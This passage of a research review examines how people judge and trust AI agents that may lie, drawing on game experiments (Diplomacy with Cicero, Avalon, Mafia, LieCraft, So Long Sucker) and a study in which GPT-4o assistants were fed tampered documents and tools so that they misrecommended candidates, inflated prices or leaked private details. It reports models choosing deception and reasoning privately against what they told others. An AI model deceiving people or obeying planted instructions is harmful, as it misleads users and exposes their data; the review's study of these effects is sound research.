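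Players in role A also had no record of how earlier players in role B had behaved, so they had no evidence that their estimates were too low. An experimenter could test whether the pessimism lasts by showing players in role A the 78% figure and letting them choose again.

Silence had the largest effect. Only 9 of 32 As trusted a B who could have made a promise with one click but sent nothing. About two-thirds of these silent Bs rolled, though the As' suspicion was understandable. With only 32 pairs, the true figures could be quite different.

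### Agents that sometimes break their promises

In the ChatGPT experiment, a human always decided whether to keep the promise. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, let AI agents make promises to people and break them. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner each time, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing.

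Some participants played with other people and the rest with GPT-4 agents. Each agent had one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own points, cooperative agents aimed to help their partner, and fair agents balanced both sides' interests with a slight preference for their own. None of the prompts told the agents to break promises. Half the participants knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

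The percentages below are for those participants and come from an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*:

| Partner | Partner broke an agreement to cooperate | Participant broke one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% |

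Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less often with the other two kinds of agent. The lower rate for cooperative agents is surprising, because those agents never broke an agreement.

Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, so their low cooperation with these agents does not show a lack of trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate earns the most by defecting. Many participants apparently trusted these agents to keep their word and took advantage of it. A researcher who used cooperation to measure trust would therefore have recorded low trust in the most reliable partners in the experiment.

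Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents did better because they behaved more like people, who cooperate but stop when others don't. They also found that participants cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. This effect looks modest in the fitted curve from an earlier version of their paper. Predicted cooperation is 32% with an agent that never breaks promises, peaks at about 38% when the agent breaks roughly 18% of them, and falls to about 16% when it breaks 90%.

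Even that small rise may not have been caused by broken promises. The three personas differed in how they wrote and bargained as well as in how often they kept their promises. The agents also considered the results of earlier rounds, so participants' behaviour may have influenced how often the agents broke promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. An experimenter could test whether broken promises cause the rise by keeping the messages the same and randomly assigning agents to break 0%, 10% or 30% of their promises.

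### When the same partner comes back

People have much less reason to exploit a reliable agent if they will meet it again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner.

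A game therefore lasted five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the player defects and then defects for the rest of the game, cooperating throughout earns an average of 150 points, while defecting from the start earns 105. Trusting a partner like this also earns the most points, which was not true in Wang and colleagues' game.

Without conversation, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, although this gap was no longer clear by the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show that conversation removed a prejudice against machines.

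Participants had good reason to cooperate, because the AI opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always caused it. If anything, the 49% without chat looks like undertrust, since many participants defected against a partner that would usually have cooperated, and they had seven games to learn this.

People's strategies also depended on whether their partner was an AI or a human. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, when there was a chat before every round, 40% of participants cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% with a human. The most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's last move, which punishes a defection one round later.

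Unconditional cooperation is safe with an agent that never defects first, but it would leave people exposed to one that behaved well until more points were at stake, as many of the human senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's game did. The experiment with GPT-5.2 can't show whether people would have kept cooperating with such an agent, because GPT-5.2 defected so seldom that participants who would have retaliated behaved almost the same as those who wouldn't.

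Some evidence suggests that people are less forgiving of machines. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with AI agents, some of which were labelled as human. They were more willing to restore trust in the supposed humans than in agents labelled as language models. An experimenter could combine the two designs by having the AI chat, cooperate for several rounds and then defect once at a random point. Participants' responses would show whether they had been cooperating unconditionally or had just never had a reason to stop.

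## Games with hidden roles and several players

In games such as Avalon, Mafia and Diplomacy, a player hears claims from several others at once and sees how everyone reacts to them. The rules give players good reasons to lie. Avalon and Mafia assign roles in secret, and a minority wins by passing as members of the majority. In Diplomacy, players know each other's sides but not each other's plans, so a player can gain by promising to help a neighbour and then attacking.

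### One lie from start to finish

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Avalon with four Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know who everyone is, while each Good player knows only their own role. In each round, a leader proposes a party to go on a quest, the players discuss it, and at least four of the six must approve it. The party's members then vote secretly for the quest to succeed or fail, and a single fail vote makes it fail. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed quests or five rejected parties in a row.

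Suppose Cara and Dev are Evil. Cara goes on the first quest with Elif, who is Good, and makes it fail with her vote. Cara's role and vote are private information. She tells the group that she voted for success and that Elif must therefore be Evil. Elif says the same about Cara.

Finn, who is Good, has to decide what to believe. If Evil players always sabotage quests and never accuse each other, exactly one of Cara and Elif is Evil, and the other Evil player is equally likely to be Dev, Gus or Hana. Finn has no evidence favoring either accuser, so Cara's claim has a 50% chance of being true.

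Dev now proposes a party of himself, Cara and Finn. Finn will put the chance that the party contains no Evil players at two-thirds if he fully believes Cara, but at one-third if he gives her claim the correct probability of 50%. Finn, Gus and the two Evil players approve the party, the quest fails, and Evil needs only one more failure to win.

Finn's vote doesn't show whether he trusted Cara too much. No other party of three had a better than one-third chance of being free of Evil players, so he could sensibly have voted for this one even if he thought Cara was as likely as not to be lying.

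The result of the game is an even poorer measure of whether Finn believed Cara. She could have let the second quest succeed to build trust, and then Finn would have lost nothing that round by wrongly believing her. If he had disbelieved her and voted against the party, the others could have outvoted him. To find out whether he believed her, an experimenter would need to ask him privately, right after her claim, how likely he thought it was to be true.

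### Honest AI teammates in Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues ran an Avalon experiment with 44 participants. In every game, two people played the Evil roles against a Good team of one person and three AI agents. Each group played once with GRAIL, an agent that combines a language model with a statistical model of who is likely to be Evil, and once with OpenAI's o4-mini. Participants didn't know that some players were AI agents, although some may have guessed because GRAIL tended to repeat itself.

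The Good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (p = 0.054). After each game, participants rated the Good players from 1 to 5 on how much they had contributed to the team's success and how helpful their comments were. GRAIL scored higher than o4-mini on both. It also scored higher than the human teammates for helpfulness, but not reliably for contribution.

Neither question measures trust. Two of the three people in each game were Evil and already knew everyone's role, so only the Good participant had to work out whom to trust. The AI agents were always Good, so this participant could trust them too little but never had the chance to catch one lying for Evil.

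Good agents can still make honest errors. In separate games without people, both kinds of agent sometimes misstated what had happened, though GRAIL did so less often.

GRAIL could serve as an approximate benchmark receiver. Its statistical model, trained on over 100,000 past games, estimates each player's role from the parties, votes and quest results. When voting on parties in the human games, GRAIL was better than the participants at telling which ones contained an Evil player. An experimenter could give one AI agent an Evil role, ask the Good participant how likely each player is to be Evil, and compare the answers with GRAIL's estimates.

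### A language model among Mafia players

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents played Mafia and could be on either side. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. Everyone votes to remove one suspect each day, and the mafia removes a bystander each night. The bystanders win by voting out the whole mafia, and the mafia wins by outnumbering the bystanders.

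Sixty-four people played 21 games in a text chat. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including one agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Players knew that one player was an AI agent, but not which one. The main question was whether the agent could choose when to speak as naturally as a person does.

After the game, 59.6% of people correctly identified the agent, compared with about one in seven expected from random guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless describe people as struggling to detect it. The agent's messages were more than twice as long as people's, which may have helped people identify it. People who recognise an AI may still not know whether it is lying.

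The agent won about as often as people in the same role did. This is almost bound to happen in a team game, because an agent playing as a bystander wins or loses with the human bystanders. A mafia player who lies badly could still win often with a skilled partner.

Votes are also a doubtful measure of belief. The player who talked most in a discussion was especially likely to be voted out, and people can talk a lot without lying. Eckhaus and colleagues didn't ask players whether they believed particular messages, so the experiment can't show how well people judged the agent's claims.

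### Labelling every message in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is better suited to measuring belief in single claims because players negotiate in private, two at a time. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by capturing 18 of them. Each turn, the players exchange messages and then reveal their orders at the same time.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) collects messages from 12 games between people. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they thought it was. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a survey and collection of deception datasets, notes that labels from receivers are unusual. A well-known set of Mafia games, like the RogueAI study, labels messages only by the sender's randomly assigned role.

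The games contain 17,289 messages. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 842 lies among them (4.9%), 286 of them about moves. Some messages lack a label from the sender or the receiver, according to *PU-Lie* (2025). Researchers should leave those out when comparing what senders meant with what receivers believed.

Putting the two labels together gives four combinations: a true message that the receiver believes, a true message that the receiver doubts, a lie that the receiver believes and a lie that the receiver catches. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used the same labels in 24 games that included people and an AI agent. Their totals for the 2,276 messages between people give these frequencies:

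| | Receiver did not suspect a lie | Receiver suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender did not mark it as a lie | 2,074 (91.1%) | 157 (6.9%) |
| Sender marked it as a lie | 40 (1.8%) | 5 (0.2%) |

The top row includes messages that senders marked as neutral, as well as truthful ones. The bottom row covers more than the lies in Peskov and colleagues' games, where a lie was typically a statement the sender knew to be false. Players in the later games could also mark hedging, or anything else they considered deceptive.

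Receivers caught 5 of the 45 lies, compared with about three if they had assigned their 162 suspicions at random. Treating unsuspected messages as accepted gives a d′ of about 0.25, nearly the same as in the RogueAI interrogation game, and a criterion of about −1.35, which indicates a strong bias toward accepting messages. But with so few lies, the true d′ could be from about −0.2 to 0.7.

The players were sensible to believe most of these messages, since only 2% were lies. A player who never suspected anyone would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 91% for the actual players. But blind trust isn't necessarily the best strategy, because believing one lie about an attack can do more harm than many needless suspicions.

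### How people treated Cicero

The AI agent in these games was Cicero, which Meta released in 2022. It plans its moves with one system and writes its messages with a language model. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The people came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They knew they would face bots but not which players were bots. By the end of a game, they could usually tell.

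People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the 7.1% for messages from other people. It is hard to say whether this was undertrust, because Cicero didn't label which of its own messages were lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead used software to compare players' promised moves with their actual orders. The software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people.

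So people seem to have been more suspicious of the more reliable player. The evidence is weak, because only about half of the software's flags were correct and it couldn't detect false offers of alliance. A broken commitment may also be an honest change of plan. Cicero writes its messages to fit its planned moves, so an experimenter could record the plan behind each message and check whether a promise was false when Cicero made it.

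People were less honest with Cicero too. They marked 273 of their messages to it (about 5.3%) as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

The experiment also measured reliance directly. People entered their planned moves before the conversation in each turn, so the researchers could see when someone changed a plan to follow another player's suggestion. People adopted 21.1% of the moves that other people tried to persuade them to make, but only 10.9% of Cicero's. This resembles a quiz that asks for a person's own answer before showing the AI's. But Diplomacy has no answer key, and following a suggestion from an excellent player who is also a rival may help or hurt.

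Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 player slots, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally skilled. The wins are weak evidence about its honesty or persuasiveness, because talking barely affects how well it plays. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. Some copies could send real messages, and others could send only random messages from old games. Copies playing France averaged 2.8 more supply centres than copies playing Russia, while the most useful kind of message added an average of 0.2, too little to distinguish from zero.

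### How much trust does a promise deserve?

The buying game assigns a fixed number of points to each outcome, but a broken promise in Diplomacy may not do any harm until several turns later, so a researcher has to estimate what each possible move is worth to judge whether someone should have accepted an offer.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for help and promises a move in return. Compared with keeping to its own plan, Italy gains G by helping if Austria keeps the promise, and loses L by helping if Austria breaks it. If p is the chance that Austria keeps its word, Italy should help when:

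p > L/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 15, the threshold is 0.6, as in the buying game.

The 2025 paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues shows how to estimate such quantities. Cicero has a value function, which predicts how well a player will do in future after a given set of orders. The researchers use it to calculate three signs that an offer may be too good to be true:

- The bait is how much the receiver gains by accepting if the other player keeps the promise. This is G.
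- The switch is how much worse off a receiver who accepts will be if the other player breaks the promise than if they keep it.
- The edge is how much the other player gains if the receiver accepts and they then follow a different plan.

The switch differs from L because L compares accepting a false offer with refusing it. The same value function can also calculate L.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a classifier on these three numbers and the text of the messages. They tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, and report that 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, but this figure doesn't show how many lies it missed. A language model that judged messages from their text, the state of the board and Cicero's predicted orders flagged nearly half of the messages as deceptive, so it would have been useless for deciding which ones to distrust.

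These estimates are a reasonable benchmark for what is at stake in an offer. They are less useful for judging p, which depends on the two players' history and on what each has heard from others. The estimates also depend on Cicero's predictions of how the game will continue, and people may play differently.

### Choosing to be the liar in LieCraft

Avalon and Mafia assign the deceptive roles, so an Evil player's lies don't show whether that player would have chosen to deceive. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players each secretly choose to be a cooperator or a defector at the start of each mission. Defectors then learn everyone's role, while cooperators learn no one else's.

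A mission has up to five events, and each player secretly plays a card in each one. Some cards help the mission and others harm it. The players see which cards were played but not who played them, then discuss what happened. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote.

In Olson and colleagues' example scoring, choosing to defect earns 2 points. Defectors earn 5 more for sabotaging the mission if the cooperators don't correctly accuse any of them. Cooperators gain 5 for accusing a defector, lose 5 for accusing another cooperator and get nothing if they accuse nobody. Players in both roles also earn points for playing cards that suit their role.

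Suppose one player defects in the first mission and plays three harmful cards, enough for the sabotage bonus. The defector earns 3 points for the cards and 2 for the role, plus 5 if the cooperators fail to identify them, for a total of 10 if the deception succeeds and 5 if it fails. If the four cooperators play a total of 16 helpful cards, each earns 4 points for the cards and ends with 9 after a correct accusation or −1 after a false one.

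In LieCraft, a cooperator may have no helpful card to play, so a harmful card doesn't prove that its player is a defector. Olson and colleagues calculate that five cooperators playing as well as possible will still produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions. In Avalon, by contrast, a failed quest always means that someone sabotaged it.

In the experiment, twelve language models, all from 2025 or earlier, played more than 1,000 games against each other. People did not play and only checked a sample of 100 labels describing how the models deceived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. Cooperation also varied with the story around the game. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated when the game was about insurance, but only 12% of the time when it was about policing.

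Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a game whose rules offer both roles and whose points make defecting worthwhile. The results are more useful for showing that the right level of suspicion depends on the model. If each copy chose its role independently, a cooperator playing with four copies of Claude would face no defectors in about 81% of missions, while one playing with four copies of Gemini would almost always face at least one.

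Labelling LieCraft's messages as true or false would miss much of the deception, as it would with Sutter's truth-telling senders. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptions as a defector, and most of the rest were attempts to influence the discussion or shift blame. A version with human players would need to ask them whom they suspected as well as which statements they believed.

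### Winning without catching lies

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players capture each other's chips, and they need alliances to survive but have to betray their allies to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), a self-published report, covers games that members of the public played online against three language models. People won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good.

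The report concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not on people. However, it didn't measure whether people believed what the models told them. A person could believe every false promise and still win by making better captures.

The report offers a more convincing explanation, which is that people could wait while the models weakened each other and then finish off the survivors. When a model captured chips, it targeted another model 86% of the time, compared with 67% if it had picked at random among its three opponents. People won 88.4% of their games, which left the three models at the table an average of less than 4% each. Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the most complex games against other models and only 3.7% against people, but that drop need not mean that its ability to deceive collapsed.

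Only about one session in ten led to a completed game. If people tended to quit when they were losing, the win rate would be too high. Among people who played at least one turn and then left, only 0.7% had already been eliminated, which suggests that few quit because they had been eliminated. But some may have left earlier because they expected to lose. The 605 games may also include several by the same person.

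The report counts 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in the games with people, and 1,000 of them are "as promised". A player who has kept a promise might well say this, so the count doesn't measure lying. The report has better evidence from the games without people, where there were 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted what it told the other players. The software also recorded private reasoning in the games with people. Comparing that reasoning with the models' messages, and asking people which messages they believed, would make So Long Sucker a much better test of trust.

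### Alliances, skill and dependent results

Group games involve aspects of trust that two-player games leave out. A player can ask an ally whether a third player is lying, notice who defends whom, or go along with a doubtful claim to preserve an alliance. If AI agents are going to join group discussions and negotiations, researchers will need to study how people handle these situations.

The same features make the results harder to interpret. In the Avalon example, Dev might back up Cara's story, and Finn might treat this as independent support when the two are secretly partners. The experimenter would need to know whether Finn trusted Cara, trusted Dev or just went by how many players agreed. Results also depend on skill, because an expert can recover after believing a lie and a beginner can spot every lie and still lose.

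Players also influence each other, so their judgements aren't independent evidence. If one player announces that an agent is lying, four others may start to doubt it, but the experimenter has seen only one judgement spread through the group. Messages from the same game can also be alike because of an unusually honest player or a long-running feud.

A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If each game supplies m messages and ρ is the correlation between judgements in the same game, a sample of n messages is worth only about:

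n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the Cicero experiment, people sent each other about 95 messages per game. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the 2,276 messages would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. Researchers should therefore treat the game as the unit of analysis, which leaves 24 games for Cicero, 21 for Mafia and 15 per agent for Avalon. They also need to allow for people who play more than once, as the Mafia players did.

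An experimenter could keep some of the realism by recording a real game and cutting the recording just after an agent makes a claim. Hundreds of new participants could each watch it alone, say how likely the claim is to be true and earn money for accuracy. Their judgements would be independent and based on the same evidence. They couldn't question the agent or form alliances of their own, so the experimenter would still need some live games to see whether people act on their beliefs when an ally asks for their vote.

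## How people respond to deceptive agents outside an announced game

Players of Avalon, Diplomacy and RogueAI know beforehand that someone may lie to them. People who ask an AI assistant to book a trip or shortlist job applicants don't expect to be deceived, and they have work to finish. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this situation by giving people everyday tasks to complete with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. The study had no points and no rules that permitted lying.

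### Office work with a compromised assistant

The 303 participants came from an online recruitment site and were paid €9 an hour regardless of their decisions. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and about half used language models every day. Each did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs, writing a medical report from a patient's questionnaire, comparing the prices of two ride services or answering email. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

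In every task, the researchers had tampered with the documents, stored information or tools that the assistant relied on. As a result, the assistant might recommend the wrong candidate, overstate a patient's risk, quote too high a price for one company or pass on private details.

Some of these false claims were honest errors by the assistant. If it repeats what a falsified document says, only the attacker has lied. The assistant came closer to lying in the ride-price task, because it had the true price and raised it. In both cases, the assistant had no payoff from which a suspicious user could infer its motive.

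A tutorial encouraged participants to work naturally and concentrate on the task. Participants learned about the tampering only afterwards. Each saw one of three warnings: a general disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or a pop-up that interrupted them when the assistant produced suspicious output and required acknowledgement.

A questionnaire then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

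| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Pop-up alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer could describe what had gone wrong. The figure was 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the pop-up, although the paper labels the second number inconsistently.

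### What the low figures mean

Li and colleagues report that only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, but this figure covers only the disclaimer group and is probably a share of tasks, not people. The rate across all three groups was 14.1%, yet the paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack. Both numbers can be right if 14.1% is a share of tasks, because each participant did three.

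The group sizes are also unclear, because the text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, such uneven groups would need an explanation, and the 5-point difference between the reminder and the pop-up could easily be due to chance. The difference between the disclaimer and the pop-up is too large to be due to chance.

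The pop-up helped much more in some tasks than in others. It raised the share of people who noticed from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for ride prices. Li and colleagues suggest that interruptions help when people can easily check the output. That makes sense, since rereading a letter is easier than checking a price. But if only 60 people saw the pop-up, about 20 did each task, so the 15% for ride prices would be about three people.

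The evidence that technical experts are more vulnerable is even weaker. Their 2.8-point disadvantage in the disclaimer group could easily be due to chance, and people with relevant expertise did a different set of tasks.

The study's biggest weakness is that it reports no group whose assistant worked properly. Some people would probably have found something questionable in that assistant's output too. Suppose 5% of those shown the disclaimer would have done so. Noticing 8.6% of the attacks then gives a d′ of about 0.28. If 17% of those shown the pop-up would have raised the same false alarm, noticing 25% of the attacks also gives a d′ of about 0.28. In that case, the pop-up would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling bad output from good.

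Noticing a problem is also different from acting on it. A participant might see something odd in a letter and send it anyway, or reject the wrong candidate for an unrelated reason. The software recorded what participants did, but the main results come from the questionnaire. An experimenter could measure reliance by comparing how many people choose a particular candidate when the assistant is working properly and when it has a hidden instruction to favour that candidate.

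Li and colleagues also conclude that people recognise risky tasks but don't behave more safely in them. Participants rated the problem in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, they learned about the manipulation from the rating question itself, so their ratings can't show that they were aware of any danger while working.

Calling most of these participants overtrusting would be harsh, because they had no reason to expect sabotage, lost no money by missing it and, in some tasks, had little evidence of it. More worryingly, many people who missed an attack said afterwards that they now trusted AI assistants more, including people who had seen the reminders or pop-ups. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

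### Why people may behave differently in a game

The 8.6% isn't comparable to the 56.6% of RogueAI players who found the deceptive agent. A RogueAI player who guesses will be right half the time, while people who have to volunteer that something is wrong can easily score close to zero. A fair comparison would use the same agent and the same claims in both settings.

People are probably more suspicious of an agent in these games than in ordinary use, because rules that permit lying give them a reason to doubt everything it says. The games therefore probably overstate how many false and true claims people reject in ordinary use.

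To test this, an experimenter could turn the buying game into a shopping task and give two groups the same assistant and products. The experimenter would tell only one group that sellers pay some assistants to recommend bad products. If this announcement makes people reject more claims of both kinds but leaves d′ unchanged, it has changed only their acceptance bias. The experimenter would also have to check that people had read the announcement, since only 24% of Li and colleagues' disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer.

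False claims are also far more common in these games than in ordinary use. When half of all claims are false, players have constant reminders to be careful. Someone whose assistant has been right fifty times in a row may stop checking, so games probably underestimate how often a rare lie succeeds, although believing that lie isn't necessarily overtrust.

An experiment on how often an agent deceives could give everyone 100 claims, with feedback after each one, and make 50%, 10% or 2% of them false, depending on the group. Two of the false claims would be the same in every group, and the experimenter would compare how often people accepted them. Their positions would have to be random, because the timing of errors can affect trust. Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) studied how 364 people responded to an AI classifier's errors in military security and social media moderation, and found that trust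 depended on when the errors came and how serious they were, not just on how many there were.

People in Li and colleagues' study had expectations similar to those in ordinary use, but they met deception more often because every task involved an attack. One teacher had thought that AI needed double-checking but found this assistant "just fine".

The effect of small payoffs is harder to assess. If a bad purchase loses a few pence, people may accept a claim that they would check before spending their own money. Games would then overstate reliance in serious decisions, and in the paid quizzes people did ask for less AI advice when money was at stake. But players see a lost point immediately, whereas someone whose assistant leaks private details may never find out, and so may rely on it for longer than a player would.

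An experimenter could randomly assign people to gain 10p, £1 or £10 from a good purchase and lose 15p, £1.50 or £15, respectively, from a bad one. The ratio stays the same, so a benchmark receiver who cares only about average winnings would make the same choices in every group. Each person should make only one decision, so that the payment isn't spread over many rounds. A second version could tell people about a loss a week later, to test whether they rely on the agent more when mistakes are slow to appear.

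A final reason games probably overstate how many lies people notice is that players are looking for lies, while people at work are thinking about their work. One of Li and colleagues' participants explained missing the risk alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems".

A test would give two groups the same conversation with a travel assistant. One group would earn money for planning a good trip within a budget, and the other for marking false claims. Afterwards, everyone would say how likely each claim was to be true. Both groups should know that some claims may be false, because otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the announcement.

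### What people expect of an AI opponent

People also enter a game with expectations about AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured the effect of these expectations in a number-guessing game with no messages and no lying. The players were 72 University of Edinburgh students, who took part in April 2024.

Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to choose about 50 should choose a lower number. If the others have worked this out, the player should go lower again, and so on down to zero, the equilibrium. A player's choice therefore depends on how far they think the others will take this reasoning.

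The 72 students chose 29 on average when they played against two other students, and 3 of them chose zero. When they played against ChatGPT and Claude, the average fell to 23, and 11 chose zero. When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked those 11 why, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, with everyone choosing zero and sharing the prize.

So the evidence that people expect cooperation comes from four students' explanations. Practice may also explain some of the fall in the average, because everyone played against people before playing against the models. In one session, the matching game against people was also the students' first. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks to about 4 points and could be due to chance.

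The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. Any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50, so the students who chose zero beat the models despite expecting them to choose completely different numbers. These students could not have told from their winnings that they had misjudged their opponents.

Expectations like these can also become outdated or be wrong about a particular model. In a study described by HSE University, a language model adjusted to its opponents as a good human player would, choosing numbers close to zero against game theory conference participants and much higher ones against first-year undergraduates.

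Cooperation may be harder to predict. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between companies and between generations of models. Someone who correctly expects an AI agent to be clever may therefore be wrong to expect it to cooperate.

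### When a prior belief looks like a response to the agent

These beliefs can determine what people do in a lying game. In the buying game where 80% of agents are paid, receivers should pass if they expect the paid agents to play rationally and lie about every bad item, but buy if they expect those agents to be more cooperative and lie about only half of the bad items.

The receiver who buys trusts the agent more, but not because of anything the agent did. If an experimenter had given that receiver a friendlier agent, the experimenter could easily have attributed the extra trust to the friendliness. Random assignment protects against this mistake when groups are large, because each group will include both kinds of receiver. But random assignment doesn't show which receiver's trust is better calibrated.

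Other beliefs change people's choices without changing their trust. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. In *Intrinsic Honesty and Trust in AI*, people playing a trust game were less trusting when the AI started with the same endowment as they did, which the study attributes to perceived fairness. A partner's endowment is no evidence of its honesty, so people may have seen less reason to share with an AI that already had plenty.

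Experimenters can fix this by asking people about the agent before the first round. In the buying game, they could ask, "Of 100 paid agents that see a bad item, how many will call it good?" They would pay people for accuracy, then tell a random half of them how often the model called bad items good in testing. If this changes what people buy, their earlier belief was affecting their purchases. Barak and Costa-Gomes collected paid predictions about the other students' choices, but for the models they had only unpaid explanations written afterwards.

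### Who is allowed to lie?

Li and colleagues couldn't announce the tampering without changing the behaviour they wanted to study. They got approval from an ethics board and explained the deception to participants at the end. Many economists would still have objected. Collins (2025) explains in *The AI that wasn't* that some economics journals reject without review any experiment that deceives its participants.

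Economists who oppose deception in experiments have two main reasons. Participants who suspect a trick may respond to it instead of the stated rules. And people who discover that one experimenter lied may stop believing the next, which can spoil other researchers' experiments. Psychologists tend to think a ban would do more harm than deception does, because some questions are hard to study without deceiving participants. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a survey of more than 500 researchers that found this split.

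According to Collins, studies of how people use computers have no such rule and often present invented output as the work of an AI. In one of his examples, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate to a meal. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as an AI's, so that they could control which mistakes appeared and how often.

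Invented answers are convenient, but participants may not believe they come from an AI, in which case the experiment doesn't measure trust in AI. Using a real model avoids this problem, and language models have made that much easier. The experimenter can save a model's real answers, choose some for the experiment and tell participants how they were chosen. Without that explanation, even real answers can give a false impression of how often the model is right.

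False statements about accuracy damage a study of calibration more directly. Collins describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) that told people an AI was 85% accurate when it was right only 66.5% of the time on the test data. The researchers also picked practice questions on which it was right 85% of the time. Someone who, working alone, would be right 75% of the time should follow an adviser that is 85% accurate, but not one that is 66.5% accurate. A participant who followed the AI because they believed the instructions used the information they had well, so the researchers caused any overtrust.

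Practice wouldn't have corrected the mistake either. There were only 15 practice questions, and even with a random selection, 12 right answers would be consistent with an accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

### Lying within the rules and lying about them

An experimenter can study deception without lying to participants. When a paid agent in the buying game calls a bad item good, it deceives the receiver, but the experimenter has warned in the instructions that this might happen. The experimenter would be lying if they told participants that 40% of agents were paid when 80% were, or that they were playing with an AI when it was a colleague typing in the next room.

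A receiver who falls for the agent's lie learns to be more careful with agents, but one who finds out that the share stated in the instructions was false learns that the instructions can't be relied on. The benchmark receiver is defined on the assumption that the instructions are true, so it can't be used to judge that person's later choices. The experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and See describe misled participants about its setup in this way, by presenting an automatic controller as another person.

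*What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (2022) reports broad agreement that experimenters shouldn't give false information, but much less agreement about omissions and misleading wording. One borderline case, from the USC Schaeffer Center's *To deceive or not to deceive*, is telling people that a study has 10 questions and then asking 20. The quiz with Claude as an adviser is similarly hard to classify, because its organisers didn't mention the coin toss that decided which answer Claude would defend.

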